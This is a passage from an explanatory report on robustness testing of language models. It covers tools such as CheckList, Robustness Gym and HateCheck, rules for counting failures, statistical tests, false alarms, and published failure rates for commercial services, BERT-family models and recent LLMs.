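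Goel and colleagues also tried to repair a fault in Bootleg, which often linked names such as "Germany" to the country when the sentence was about its football team. They trained a small version of the system, changed the training labels from country to team wherever a phrase such as "match against" came just before the name, and trained it further. It then mistook a team for a country 161 times instead of 216, but it mistook a country for a team 254 times instead of 201, so the total only fell from 417 to 415. Some of the new "mistakes" may be correct, since Wikipedia's own labels are sometimes wrong, and the researchers wanted a system for sports questions that prefers teams. A tester who reran only the slice that exposed the fault would see the improvement and miss the new errors, which is a good reason to rerun all the old slices after a repair.

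### The state of the software

Development of Robustness Gym seems to have stopped, although its documentation still described it as "under active development" in August 2026. Safety CLI's *Robustnessgym*, a page in a database of software packages, dates the latest release, version 0.1.3, to 30 September 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / robustness-gym / robustness-gym issue stats* lists no new bug reports or proposed code changes in the year up to its last update in late 2024.

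Installing the toolkit now will probably require an isolated environment with other software from 2021. The paper's code may also need changes. The instructions that Goel and colleagues published with version 0.1.3 use a DevBench instead of a TestBench to collect slices, and in them a SliceBuilder returns two results instead of the three in the paper's examples.

CheckList is in slightly better condition, with its last change in January 2024. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 11 open issues and did not mark the project as archived. The repository of Ribeiro and colleagues was still online in March 2026. It has no numbered releases, so a tester who installs the code from there should record the commit identifier, which specifies the exact version of the code. TextFlint's code had not changed for more than two years as of April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *model-robustness*.

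Newer tools such as HELM, *perturber* and AdaTest cover parts of this work. For loading data, the Robustness Gym instructions point to Meerkat, a companion library from the same project. The ideas behind the TestBench don't depend on any of this software, and a tester can apply them with ordinary files. For the energy supplier's street-name test, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Street-name slice |
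|---|---|
| Version | 0.2.0 |
| Source | Stored complaints, January to June |
| Steps, in order | Select complaints with a street name; replace the street |
| Part edited | Body of the complaint, not the customer's address |
| Random seed | 17 |
| Software and lists | Commit of the rule, version of the tagger, street list 2 (hospital streets removed) |
| Items | 2,600 complaints read, 2,000 edited |
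| Label check | 160 edits in a fresh sample, 1 changed label |
| Change since 0.1.0 | New street list |

The last line prevents a common mistake. Suppose the supplier's old model failed 6% of version 0.1.0 and a new model fails 4.7% of version 0.2.0. The whole difference could come from removing the hospital streets, which caused false alarms. To find out whether the new model is better, the supplier has to run both models on version 0.2.0.

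## Deciding what counts as a failure and counting it

Two testers can run the same model on the same edited items and report different failure rates, because one may count every changed answer while the other counts only large changes or only answers that became wrong. The tester should choose the counting rule before running the model, because someone who has seen the results can easily pick the rule that gives the number they expected.

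### How large a change counts

The simplest rule for an INV counts a failure whenever the label changes. Ribeiro and colleagues also required the probability to move by more than 0.1. Their research models gave each tweet a probability of being positive, and the researchers treated values between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Two invented tweets show what the threshold does:

| | Probability of positive | Label | If any change of label fails | CheckList's INV rule |
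|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet A | 0.68 → 0.64 | Positive → neutral | Failure | Pass |
| Tweet B | 0.95 → 0.70 | Positive → positive | Pass | Pass |

Tweet A crossed the boundary only because it started so close. If it had fallen to 0.55, it would have failed under both rules. The threshold keeps borderline cases out of the count, so CheckList's failure rates can't be higher than the share of labels that changed, and are probably lower. For example, Google's 20.8% failure rate on location swaps means that at least 20.8% of the tweets changed label.

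Tweet B's score moved six times as far as tweet A's, yet it passes under both rules. A DIR test can catch a shift like this because Ribeiro and colleagues ignored the label in these tests and looked only at the score. After adding "You are extraordinary." to a tweet, they counted a failure if the sentiment score fell by more than 0.1, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.70 would fail. After adding "You are lame.", they counted a failure if the score rose by more than 0.1. A model that raised every tweet's score by 0.08 after the insult would pass, although every score moved in the wrong direction.

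No single threshold suits every model. A model whose probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1 will rarely change a label without a large change in probability, so the threshold removes few of its failures. It removes many more from a model that spreads its probabilities evenly. A tester comparing two models should calculate the failure rates at several thresholds, such as 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and check that the same model has the lower rate each time.

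Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, recommend measures that need no cut-off. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares all the probabilities the model gave before the edit (P) with those it gave afterwards (Q):

JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.02, but the count of changed answers stays at 0 because the answer is still "yes". In experiments, measures of this kind detected effects far more reliably than counts did. They are harder to interpret, since a company can't work out from an average divergence of 0.02 how many customers would get a different answer. They also require probabilities, so a tester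 who receives only text from a chatbot has to count changed answers.

### Three ways to summarise the same results

In this illustrative example, a tester edits 1,000 labelled items. The model answered 850 of the originals correctly.

| Original item | Edited item | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 810 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 12 |
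| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 123 |

The model gets 825 edited items right, so its accuracy falls 2.5 points, from 85.0% to 82.5%. But 67 of its answers (6.7%) changed.

If every changed answer counts as a failure, the failure rate is 6.7%. Some researchers count only answers that go from right to wrong, as *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) does for maths problems with changed names and number formats. That gives 40 failures, which is 4.0% of all items or 4.7% of the 850 that the model first got right. All three figures are correct, so readers have to check what the tester counted and divided by.

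Counting every changed answer treats the 15 repaired answers as failures and the 123 repeated mistakes as passes.

**Net accuracy change** is the share of answers the edit repaired minus the share it broke, here 1.5% − 4.0% = −2.5 points. It suits a tester who cares about the total number of errors, but it can hide many individual changes. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) changed the letters or codes that identify the answer options in 50 reasoning questions. GPT-4o got 39 right both before and after the edit, but 11 of its answers changed. Five went from right to wrong, five from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another.

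To measure worst-case accuracy, the tester makes several edits of each item and counts the item as right only if the model answers every version correctly. Suppose the tester makes five versions of the 1,000 items, each with different typing errors, and the model loses 40 of its 850 right answers on each version. If it loses the same 40 every time, the worst-case accuracy is 81.0%. If it loses a different 40 each time, the worst-case accuracy is 65.0%. The average over the five versions is the same in both cases. In Satla and Nagaraj's test, GPT-4o got only 31 of the 50 questions right in all three presentations (original, new option labels and new option order).

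Worst-case performance almost always looks worse as the tester adds versions of each item. If a model has an independent 2% chance of failing on each version, it will fail at least once on 18% of items with ten versions. Worst-case results from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of versions. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) controls for this. Its search tries many variants of a maths question until one makes the model fail, so the researchers also asked the original question as many times as the search had tried variants. Repetition alone raised the failure rate, but the search raised it further. When they ran the variants that had caused failures five more times each, the failure rate remained high.

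Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, use two measures that lie between the average and the worst case. For each item they calculate Δ, the model's average accuracy over all edited versions minus its accuracy on the original. The first measure, instability, is the average of Δ across items, ignoring its sign. If accuracy on one item goes from 90% to 50% and on another from 50% to 90%, the net change is 0 but the instability is 40 points. The second measure is the average drop among the worst-affected tenth of items.

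They put about 10,000 tokens (word pieces) of made-up words in front of exam questions. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1's accuracy didn't change on average, but its instability was 4.3 points and the worst-affected tenth lost 19.7 points. Instability can also be low because a model has few right answers to lose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, GPT-4.1's instability was 1.0 points, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly.

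### Testing whether the edit lowered accuracy

In the worked example, 40 answers broke and 15 improved. McNemar's test estimates whether chance could explain such a difference. It uses only the items that moved between right and wrong. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, each of these 55 items would be as likely to have moved one way as the other, like 55 tosses of a fair coin. With b broken and c repaired answers:

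χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15) = 625 / 55 ≈ 11.4

Chance gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 11.4 or more less than once in a thousand. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy is about 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points. A tester who treated 85.0% and 82.5% as scores from two unrelated groups of items would get a value of only 2.3 and might dismiss the difference as chance. For small counts, such as GPT-4o's five against five, calculating the exact coin-toss odds is safer than using this formula.

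Many answers can change without producing a significant result. If 30 answers had broken and 25 had been repaired, the test would give 0.5, although 55 answers had changed between right and wrong. With very large test sets, even a small drop in accuracy can be significant. On 100,000 items, 4,000 broken and 3,800 repaired answers give a value of 5.1, although accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

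Tran applied the rule for easily confused words to 1,172 school science questions. It changed around fifty of each model's answers and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.85 points, or about ten questions. If all fifty changes affected correctness, about 30 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, which gives a McNemar's test statistic of only 2.0. In one of the right-to-wrong changes, the model's answer to "Which off the following is NOT a form of precipitation?" went from "Wind" to "Snow". The models ranked a fixed list of answers instead of writing their own, so random word choice can't explain the changes.

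Two edits can also change similar numbers of predictions but affect accuracy differently. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tests models that find the right place to click on a screen. When the visual style changed, 378 of 4,680 predictions went from right to wrong and 320 went from wrong to right, for a total of 698 changes. Another kind of edit caused 726 changes, most of them harmful. The paper reports that the net effect of the style change was not distinguishable from zero, but McNemar's test on the totals gives a statistic of 4.8, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

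The difference is likely because the 4,680 predictions come from several models and types of instruction, probably on many of the same screens. McNemar's test assumes that each item provides separate evidence, but ten edits of one item don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence, because a question that confuses the model in one version will often confuse it in the others. Satla and Nagaraj deal with a similar problem by grouping questions that share a premise. They randomly redraw whole groups 2,000 times and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the results.

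### Removing false alarms and random changes

In the worked example, the edit may have changed the correct answer for some of the 67 items whose answers changed, and other answers may have changed even without the edit. Suppose the tester reads all 67 and finds that the edit changed the correct answer in 12 of them. Ten of these had counted as right to wrong, one as wrong to right, and one as wrong to a different wrong answer. A sample of the 933 unchanged answers suggests that the edit also changed the correct answer in about 2% of them, or 19 items.

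Without these 31 faulty items, 55 of the remaining 969 answers changed, including 30 that went from right to wrong and 14 that went from wrong to right. McNemar's test statistic drops from 11.4 to 5.8, so the evidence that the edit lowered accuracy is much weaker.

The tester then asks the model the 969 unedited questions a second time, and 20 answers change. Nine go from right to wrong, eight from wrong to right and three from one wrong answer to another. Subtracting them gives the last row:

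| | Changed answers | Share of items | Net accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first counted | 67 of 1,000 | 6.7% | −2.5 points |
| Without faulty items | 55 of 969 | 5.7% | −1.7 points |
| Minus changes on a repeat | 35 of 969 | 3.6% | −1.5 points |

Correcting for the repeat run lowers the failure rate by more than a third but hardly affects the accuracy change. Two runs on identical questions are equally likely to have the higher score, so random breaks and repairs tend to cancel. The subtraction corrects only the total and doesn't identify which 35 of the 55 changes the edit caused.

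Random variation also inflates instability, because increases and decreases can't cancel when the tester ignores the sign of each change. Zhang and colleagues asked each original question 20 times and each of its ten edited versions twice. To correct for the inflation, they sampled from the answers to the original question as if they were answers to edited versions, measured the instability in those samples, and subtracted it from the instability measured with the real edits.

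Random variation differs greatly between models. When Satla and Nagaraj repeated the same questions, GPT-4o changed four of its 50 answers, compared with 11 when they changed the option labels. They also tested ten models at temperature 0, a setting meant to make answers repeatable. In 500 comparisons, 26 answers changed on a repeat and 113 changed when they reordered the options. Of those 113, 33 went from right to wrong and 48 from wrong to right, so accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. Thirteen other models, run without a temperature setting, changed only one answer in 645 comparisons on a repeat and two after reordering.

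*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar gap between rerunning prompts and editing them on a test of whether models call software tools correctly. The difference between two runs of the same prompts had a standard deviation of 0.28 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. When the researchers changed the form of the prompt but not the request, it was 5.2 to 21 points.

Repeating the original question is a suitable control for the claim that an edit changes the model's answers. The claim that the model reacts to one particular feature, such as a patient's gender, needs a stricter control, which is a comparison with other changes of wording. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed 14.1%. The difference is too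 small to show that swapping the gender had more effect than paraphrasing.

In these comparisons, they told the paraphrasing model to change about the same share of the text as the edit they were checking, since larger edits tend to change more answers. When they applied the method to an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests showed a significant effect. The method still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies, so the control doesn't remove every effect.

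### Half a million tests on three language models

Cho and colleagues show how much these choices matter in a large study. They applied 36 metamorphic relations to question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and relation extraction (identifying how two people or things in a text are related), using 1,000 items per task. Not every metamorphic relation suited every task. They tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, an open model built on Mixtral. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models, but the problems of counting remain.

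In about 560,000 tests, the average failure rate was 18%:

| Task | Failure rate | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 12% | GPT-4 | 14% |
| Natural language inference | 17% | Llama 3.1 | 18% |
| Sentiment analysis | 25% | Hermes 2 | 21% |
| Relation extraction | 32% | | |

The failure rates for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. The highest came from swapping two names in an asymmetric relationship, which should change the answer from "parent" to "child", for example. Two relations with a rate of almost 0% only required the model not to answer "contradiction" for certain sentence pairs, so two of the three possible answers passed. The average therefore depends on which relations the researchers chose, and adding ten more as easy as these two would have lowered it without any change in the models.

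### Comparing answers in free text

The researchers read 967 of the failures (the paper's introduction gives 937), taking up to three from each combination of model, task and relation, and judged 62% to be real. Because this sample gives a relation that rarely fails the same weight as one that fails often, the share of real failures among all failures could be higher or lower. In earlier studies of metamorphic testing on language, the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 57%.

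The most common cause was an edit that changed the text too much, as when a misspelling rule turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", or too little to change the answer when the relation required a different one.

Other false alarms came from comparing the answers. In natural language inference, the model chooses one of three labels, so software can check whether two answers are identical. In question answering and relation extraction, the model writes its own answer, and differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were. The score had to be above 0.8 if a relation required the same answer and below 0.4 if it required a different one.

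They started with a single cut-off of 0.6, then used a preliminary sample to replace it with two, 0.4 and 0.8. Pairs that score between the two now fail whichever result the relation requires, which makes the test harder to pass and adds false alarms as well as real failures.

In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the score didn't match two answers that both meant "unknown". In relation extraction, 24% occurred because a question had several right answers. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer before the edit and the other afterwards hasn't made a mistake. Terragni (2026), one of the researchers, points out in a later article, *From Untestable to Testable*, that the similarity score in effect becomes part of the test, so its mistakes count as the model's.

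A tester can avoid much of this by asking for answers that are easy to compare. *Fragile Reasoning* had models put the final answer to each maths problem after a fixed marker, so the software could ignore the rest of the text. In multiple-choice tests, the tester should compare the content of the chosen options, because an edit may move the same answer from option B to option D. If answers have to be free text, a person should read a sample of pairs on both sides of the cut-off.

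The tester also needs a rule for answers that are missing or cut off. Satla and Nagaraj leave them out of their multiple-choice results instead of marking them wrong. This is reasonable if there are few of them, but it hides a failure if an edit often makes the model stop before it answers. Reporting the number of unusable answers for both the original and edited items would reveal this.

### What a relation misses, and what it adds

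Cho and colleagues' items came with correct answers, so they could compare the two ways of testing. These are the approximate shares of all tests:

| | Relation holds | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer correct | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

In 27% of tests, the model's answers were consistent but wrong. The original answer was wrong in about 37% of tests, and the relation missed nearly three quarters of these errors. A low failure rate therefore can't replace checking accuracy where labels exist.

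In the 11%, the original answer was right but the relation was broken. The researchers present these as faults that ordinary testing misses, and they are the best argument for using relations on data that already has labels. But some must be false alarms, and if the 62% from the hand check applied here, only about 7 of the 11 points would be real faults. A tester could also find many of these faults by grading the edited items against the original labels, since under most of the relations the correct answer should stay the same.

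The relation extraction figures are especially doubtful. The models' original answers did not match the label in about 87% of those tests, partly because questions often had several right answers but only one official one.

To check whether the failures were stable, the researchers also reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times on the same texts. Counting the first run, 28% failed all ten times, 62% failed at least six times, and 8% failed only once. They conclude that random variation isn't a major concern. Most failures did recur, but 38% of the tests failed in half the runs or fewer, so a single run is weak evidence about any one item. The researchers reran only the failures, so the study doesn't show how many of the tests that passed would sometimes fail.

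A failure that recurs in every run can still be a false alarm. Among the failures they had read, 21% of the real ones recurred in all ten runs, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad edits. A bad edit is the same in every run, so a model that correctly changes its answer to "What is the apitpul of Chile?" will probably do so each time. Repeating a test removes random failures but leaves these false alarms in the count, so the tester still has to read the failures that remain.

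Terragni advises developers to run such tests whenever the model or its instructions change and to track the failure rate. False alarms matter less in this comparison because the same bad edits are in the test each time. They can still distort it, because when an edit changes the meaning of an item, a new model may correctly change its answer where the old one did not, and its failure rate would rise even though it had improved. If the rate jumps, the tester should read the items that passed before and fail now.

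## Failures found in task-specific models and commercial services

Ribeiro and colleagues published failure rates for 58 tests on three tasks. For sentiment analysis, they tested Microsoft's Text Analytics, Google Cloud's Natural Language and Amazon's Comprehend in November 2019, and got similar results in April 2020. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on film reviews. For detecting duplicate questions, they trained the same two models on question pairs from the website Quora, and for reading comprehension they used a larger BERT.

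These models are long out of date, and the failure rates weren't typical even then, because for sentiment the researchers published only the tests with high failure rates. The results are still useful for comparing kinds of test, because the researchers ran the same models on both edited texts and template sentences.

### Noise, names and word choice

The five INV tests for sentiment all edited real tweets to airlines. This is the percentage of tweets on which each model failed, meaning that its label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1:

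| Edit | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two adjacent letters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Add a random link or user handle | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Replace a person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Replace a neutral word | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

RoBERTa had the lowest failure rate, or tied for it, on four of the five edits, although it was trained on film reviews and the commercial services were sold for use on social media. Its training may have helped because it learned only two labels, positive and negative, and a model that rarely predicts "neutral" has fewer labels to switch between. It misclassified 81.8% of plainly neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian".

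Typing errors caused more failures on the other tasks. Swapping two adjacent letters changed BERT's answer on 18.2% of question pairs and RoBERTa's on 12.0%, perhaps because the questions are short and one misspelt word is a large part of the text. In reading comprehension the rate was 11.6%. When "duty" became "udty" in a question about a steam engine, the answer changed from 7 million to 5 million. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage changed 9.8% of answers. Jia and Liang's added sentences, which they wrote to resemble the question, did far more harm.

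The services also misjudged plain opinions. When the researchers added a negative sentence such as "You are lame." to tweets, Google's sentiment score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases, compared with 5.0% for Amazon and 0.8% for Microsoft. Adding a compliment lowered the score in about 12% of cases for both Microsoft and Google. Google also misclassified 15.0% of short sentences with an obvious opinion, such as "I like this seat."

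On the other two tasks, many failures came from words that limit or compare. RoBERTa labeled 78.0% of question pairs like "Is Mark Wright a photographer?" and "Is Mark Wright an accredited photographer?" as duplicates. When a passage mentioned "a tiny purple box" and the question asked what size the box was, the larger BERT answered "purple". It failed 82.4% of questions of that type.

Results on fairness were mixed. The three services always rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, while BERT always rated them negative when the identity term was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian" and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". In reading comprehension, the larger BERT wrongly named the woman as the secretary 60.5% of the time and the man 4.0% of the time. For doctors, it wrongly named the man more often.

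### Negation

The negation tests for sentiment were all MFTs, and they produced some of the highest rates:

| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The food is not poor | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| This aircraft is not private | 40.4 | 39.6 | 74.2 | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
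| I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The benchmark would not have revealed this, because BERT scored 91.5% on film-review sentences with a negation (18% of the benchmark), only about a point below its overall 92.7%. Yet it had no other clues in the sentences in the last two rows, and it got most of them wrong.

Ribeiro and colleagues make the same claim about RoBERTa, but with weaker evidence. RoBERTa failed 95.4% of the time on sentences like "This aircraft is not private", but this is little evidence of a problem with negation, because it almost always failed on neutral sentences anyway. Its real weakness was on the test in the last row, which it failed 30.2% of the time.

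On duplicate questions, BERT and RoBERTa both seem to have treated "not" as a sign that two questions differ. BERT failed only 18.6% of pairs like "How can I become a person who is not biased?" and "How can I become a biased person?", which do differ, and RoBERTa failed none. On pairs like "How can I become a positive person?" and "How can I become a person who is not negative?", which mean the same thing, BERT failed 81.6% and RoBERTa 88.6%.

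### Time, roles and logic

The sentence "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive because the writer's present opinion counts. The commercial services got 37% to 42% of such sentences wrong, BERT 18.8% and RoBERTa 11.0%. All five models also confused the writer's opinion with other people's. On sentences like "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", their error rates ranged from 30.0% (RoBERTa) to 68.0% (Amazon).

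Questions that the writer answers show what the models were going by. Microsoft's service failed 9.0% of items like "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." but 96.8% when the answer was "No." It seems to have judged the adjective and ignored the reply. (The paper prints "negative" as the expected label for the "Yes" example, which must be a slip, since most of the models would then have failed nearly every time.)

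Duplicate questions that differ in who does what to whom gave the strangest results. These are RoBERTa's:

| Question pair | Correct answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Are tigers heavier than insects? / What is heavier, insects or tigers? | Duplicates | 100.0% |
| Is Nicole related to Heather? / Is Heather related to Nicole? | Duplicates | 100.0% |
| Does Anna love Benjamin? / Is Benjamin loved by Anna? | Duplicates | 98.6% |
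| Does Danielle support Alyssa? / Is Danielle supported by Alyssa? | Not duplicates | 100.0% |
| Is Sean hurting Ethan? / Is Ethan hurting Sean? | Not duplicates | 100.0% |

Random guessing would get half of these right on average. A model that ignored word order would call all five pairs duplicates and pass the first three. A model that only checked whether the names came in the same order would fail the first four and pass the last. RoBERTa's answers are close to the second pattern, but its failure on Sean and Ethan doesn't fit, so no single simple rule explains all its answers.

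Pronouns were equally hard for the larger BERT, which failed every item that required matching "he" and "she" to the right names. For example, given "Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser", it named Melissa as the journalist.

The logic tests had low failure rates. Reversing the order of the two questions changed BERT's answer on 4.4% of pairs and RoBERTa's on 2.2%. These are the most certain failures in the set, because the order of two questions can't affect whether they are duplicates. BERT also failed 9.7% of cases testing the rule that if question A duplicates both B and C, then B and C are duplicates, and RoBERTa failed 8.5%.

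### Why the templates found more than the edits

Sorting all the published rates by type of test shows a large gap:

| Test type | Lowest rate | Median | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| INV (edited text) | 2.2% | 10% | 24.8% |
| DIR (edited text) | 0.0% | 12.5% | 69.0% |
| MFT (mostly template sentences) | 0.0% | about 67% | 100.0% |

Every failure rate above 70% came from an MFT. BERT failed 69.0% of the cases in a DIR where the researchers rephrased a question, for example from "Can I" to "Do you think I can", and expected the model to recognise the two versions as duplicates.

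Part of the gap arises because a model passes an INV test if its prediction stays the same after the edit, even if it was wrong both times. Real text also makes the tests easier to pass. A tweet that complains about a delay, the staff and the food stays negative whichever city it names, whereas the sentiment of "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" depends on its last two words.

Templates also repeat one construction hundreds of times, so a model tends to get nearly all the items right or nearly all wrong. BERT failed every pair that asked about someone's life "before becoming" and "after becoming" an agent, and RoBERTa failed none, although their benchmark scores were 91.1% and 91.3%. A failure rate of 100% means a model can't handle one construction, but doesn't show how often customers use it. Google's 20.8% failure rate on place names is a better guide to how a model does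 in practice, because it comes from tweets that customers wrote.

Rules that edit existing text could not easily have found the worst failures. To make a tweet end in "but it wasn't", a rule would have to find the opinion, reverse it and work out the new label, and most tweets don't contain a suitable sentence. Rules can test negation when the tester knows the expected answer without reading the item, as with Naik and colleagues' "and false is not true".

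A test can also require only that the answer change. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues inserted "not" and similar words into questions that a model had answered correctly, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" Eight language models gave the same answer again in 37% to 71% of cases. So edits can also produce high failure rates when a single word determines whether an answer is correct.

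### The shortcuts behind high benchmark scores

BERT and RoBERTa scored higher than people on the duplicate-question benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues explain the contrast with the CheckList results by shortcuts, which are features that predict the correct answer in the data without being the skill the task requires. Their main evidence is three tests that edit questions containing names:

| Edit | Expected answer | BERT | RoBERTa |
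|---|---|---|---|
| Change the name in both questions | Unchanged | 11.8% | 9.4% |
| Change the name in one question | Not duplicates | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| Keep the first word and the names, and let RoBERTa write the rest | Not duplicates | 30.0% | 32.8% |

In the third test, "Will it be difficult to get a US Visa if Donald Trump gets elected?" became "Will the US accept Donald Trump?" The models called about 30% of such pairs duplicates, which supports the researchers' view that they leaned too heavily on matching names. (Some of these may be false alarms, since RoBERTa could have written a true paraphrase.)

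The second test shows the opposite problem. After the names changed, the models still called the pair duplicates about a third of the time, which a model that relied only on names would not have done. Both results make more sense if the models judged by how much the two questions shared, whether names or other wording. This would usually give the right answer on the benchmark, because people who ask the same question tend to use the same words.

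The invariance test (INV) alone would have missed this failure, because changing the name in both questions leaves their word overlap the same, and a model that relies on overlap passes. An edit that should change the answer is needed to distinguish that model from one that can tell the names apart.

### Larger models

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) trained 19 models on the duplicate-question data, some smaller than BERT and others much larger, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. All scored above 89% on the benchmark. Their accuracy varied much more on 53 CheckList tests, where the smallest OPT model got only 51%, about chance.

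The best large models did better, but none did well on every test. T5 with 11 billion parameters and RoBERTa with 355 million parameters both reached 95% accuracy on 24 of the 53 tests, but T5 scored below 60% on eight tests and RoBERTa on 15. Two newer 13-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, were no better than T5.

Scores also didn't rise steadily with model size. On 12 of the tests, at least one T5 model scored 10 or more points below the next smaller one. The same happened on 20 tests for OPT and on one for RoBERTa, but RoBERTa came in only two sizes, so its score could drop at only one step.

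No model got above 60% on seven of the tests. Two of them change a first name or a number in one of the questions, so the weakness with names persisted through a hundredfold increase in model size. Another tests whether models can tell "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" from "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?" But the labels of two others look doubtful, so the fault there may lie in the tests. One pairs "How can I become less hopeful?" with "How can I become more hopeless?", which mean the same according to the test's title, but the appendix labels the example "not duplicates". The other, called "Order does not matter for comparison", uses the example "Are dwarves warmer than men?" and "Are men warmer than dwarves?", where order clearly does matter.

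Gupta and colleagues also reran Naik and colleagues' edits for natural language inference. The best models were about 91% accurate on unedited items. Swapping letters lowered this by about a point, but the best score on items with "and false is not true" was 77%. That is much higher than the 2018 model's 39.5%, but models improved faster on typing errors than on negation.

### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) applied the method to hate speech detection in *HateCheck*. They define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one. They drew up 59 candidate skills from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people who work on online hate at charities and similar organisations. From these they built 29 tests with 3,728 short texts, mostly generated from templates. Eighteen tests contain hateful texts, and the other eleven contain harmless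 texts that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants".

Five annotators judged every text. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the text and all others from the same template. This removed 173 of the 3,901 texts.

They tested two BERT models trained on different collections of tweets and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. These are accuracies, so here a low number is bad:

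| Test | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hatred of a group | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hateful text with adjacent letters swapped | 69.9% | 58.6% | 88.7% | 11.3% |
| Hateful text with spaces between letters | 43.9% | 37.6% | 74.0% | 22.5% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
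| Counter speech that quotes hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| Slurs that a group uses for itself | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| All 3,728 texts | 63.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 33.2% |

Because 68.8% of the texts are hateful, a program that always answered "hateful" would beat both BERT models. Perspective was the best of the four, but its mistakes are the kind that would most harm the people it should protect. It flagged as hateful most texts that objected to hate and most in which members of a group used a slur among themselves.

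SiftNinja labelled nearly everything harmless, so it scored 96.2% on harmless texts that negate something hateful but missed 91% of the hateful texts. Perspective scored 3.8% on those harmless negations and 96.4% on hateful texts that negate something positive, such as denying that a group's lives matter. It probably reacted to the negative words in both. Testers need both kinds of text to tell whether a model understands negation or is biased towards one answer.

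HateCheck's templates change only the group, so it can also work like an invariance test (INV). The BERT model trained on the smaller collection correctly classified 34.9% of the texts about women and between 69% and 74% of the same texts about other groups. The other BERT model correctly classified 37.1% of the texts about disabled people and 52.3% of those about women. Perspective scored about 80% for every group.

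### HateCheck on current models

Large language models now pass almost all of HateCheck. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran the full suite on four of them in September 2026, and Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not?*, ran it on two OpenAI models and several smaller ones. Wang and Song report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on hateful texts and on harmless ones. On that measure the four systems of 2020 would have scored between 48% and 69%:

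| Model | Score on HateCheck | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (2020) | 69% | Balanced accuracy |
| DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview, MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% to 96.6% | Balanced accuracy |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | Macro-F1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | Macro-F1 |
| Decider (2 billion parameters) | 0.730 | Macro-F1 |
| Qwen3.5 (2 billion parameters) | 0.483 | Macro-F1 |

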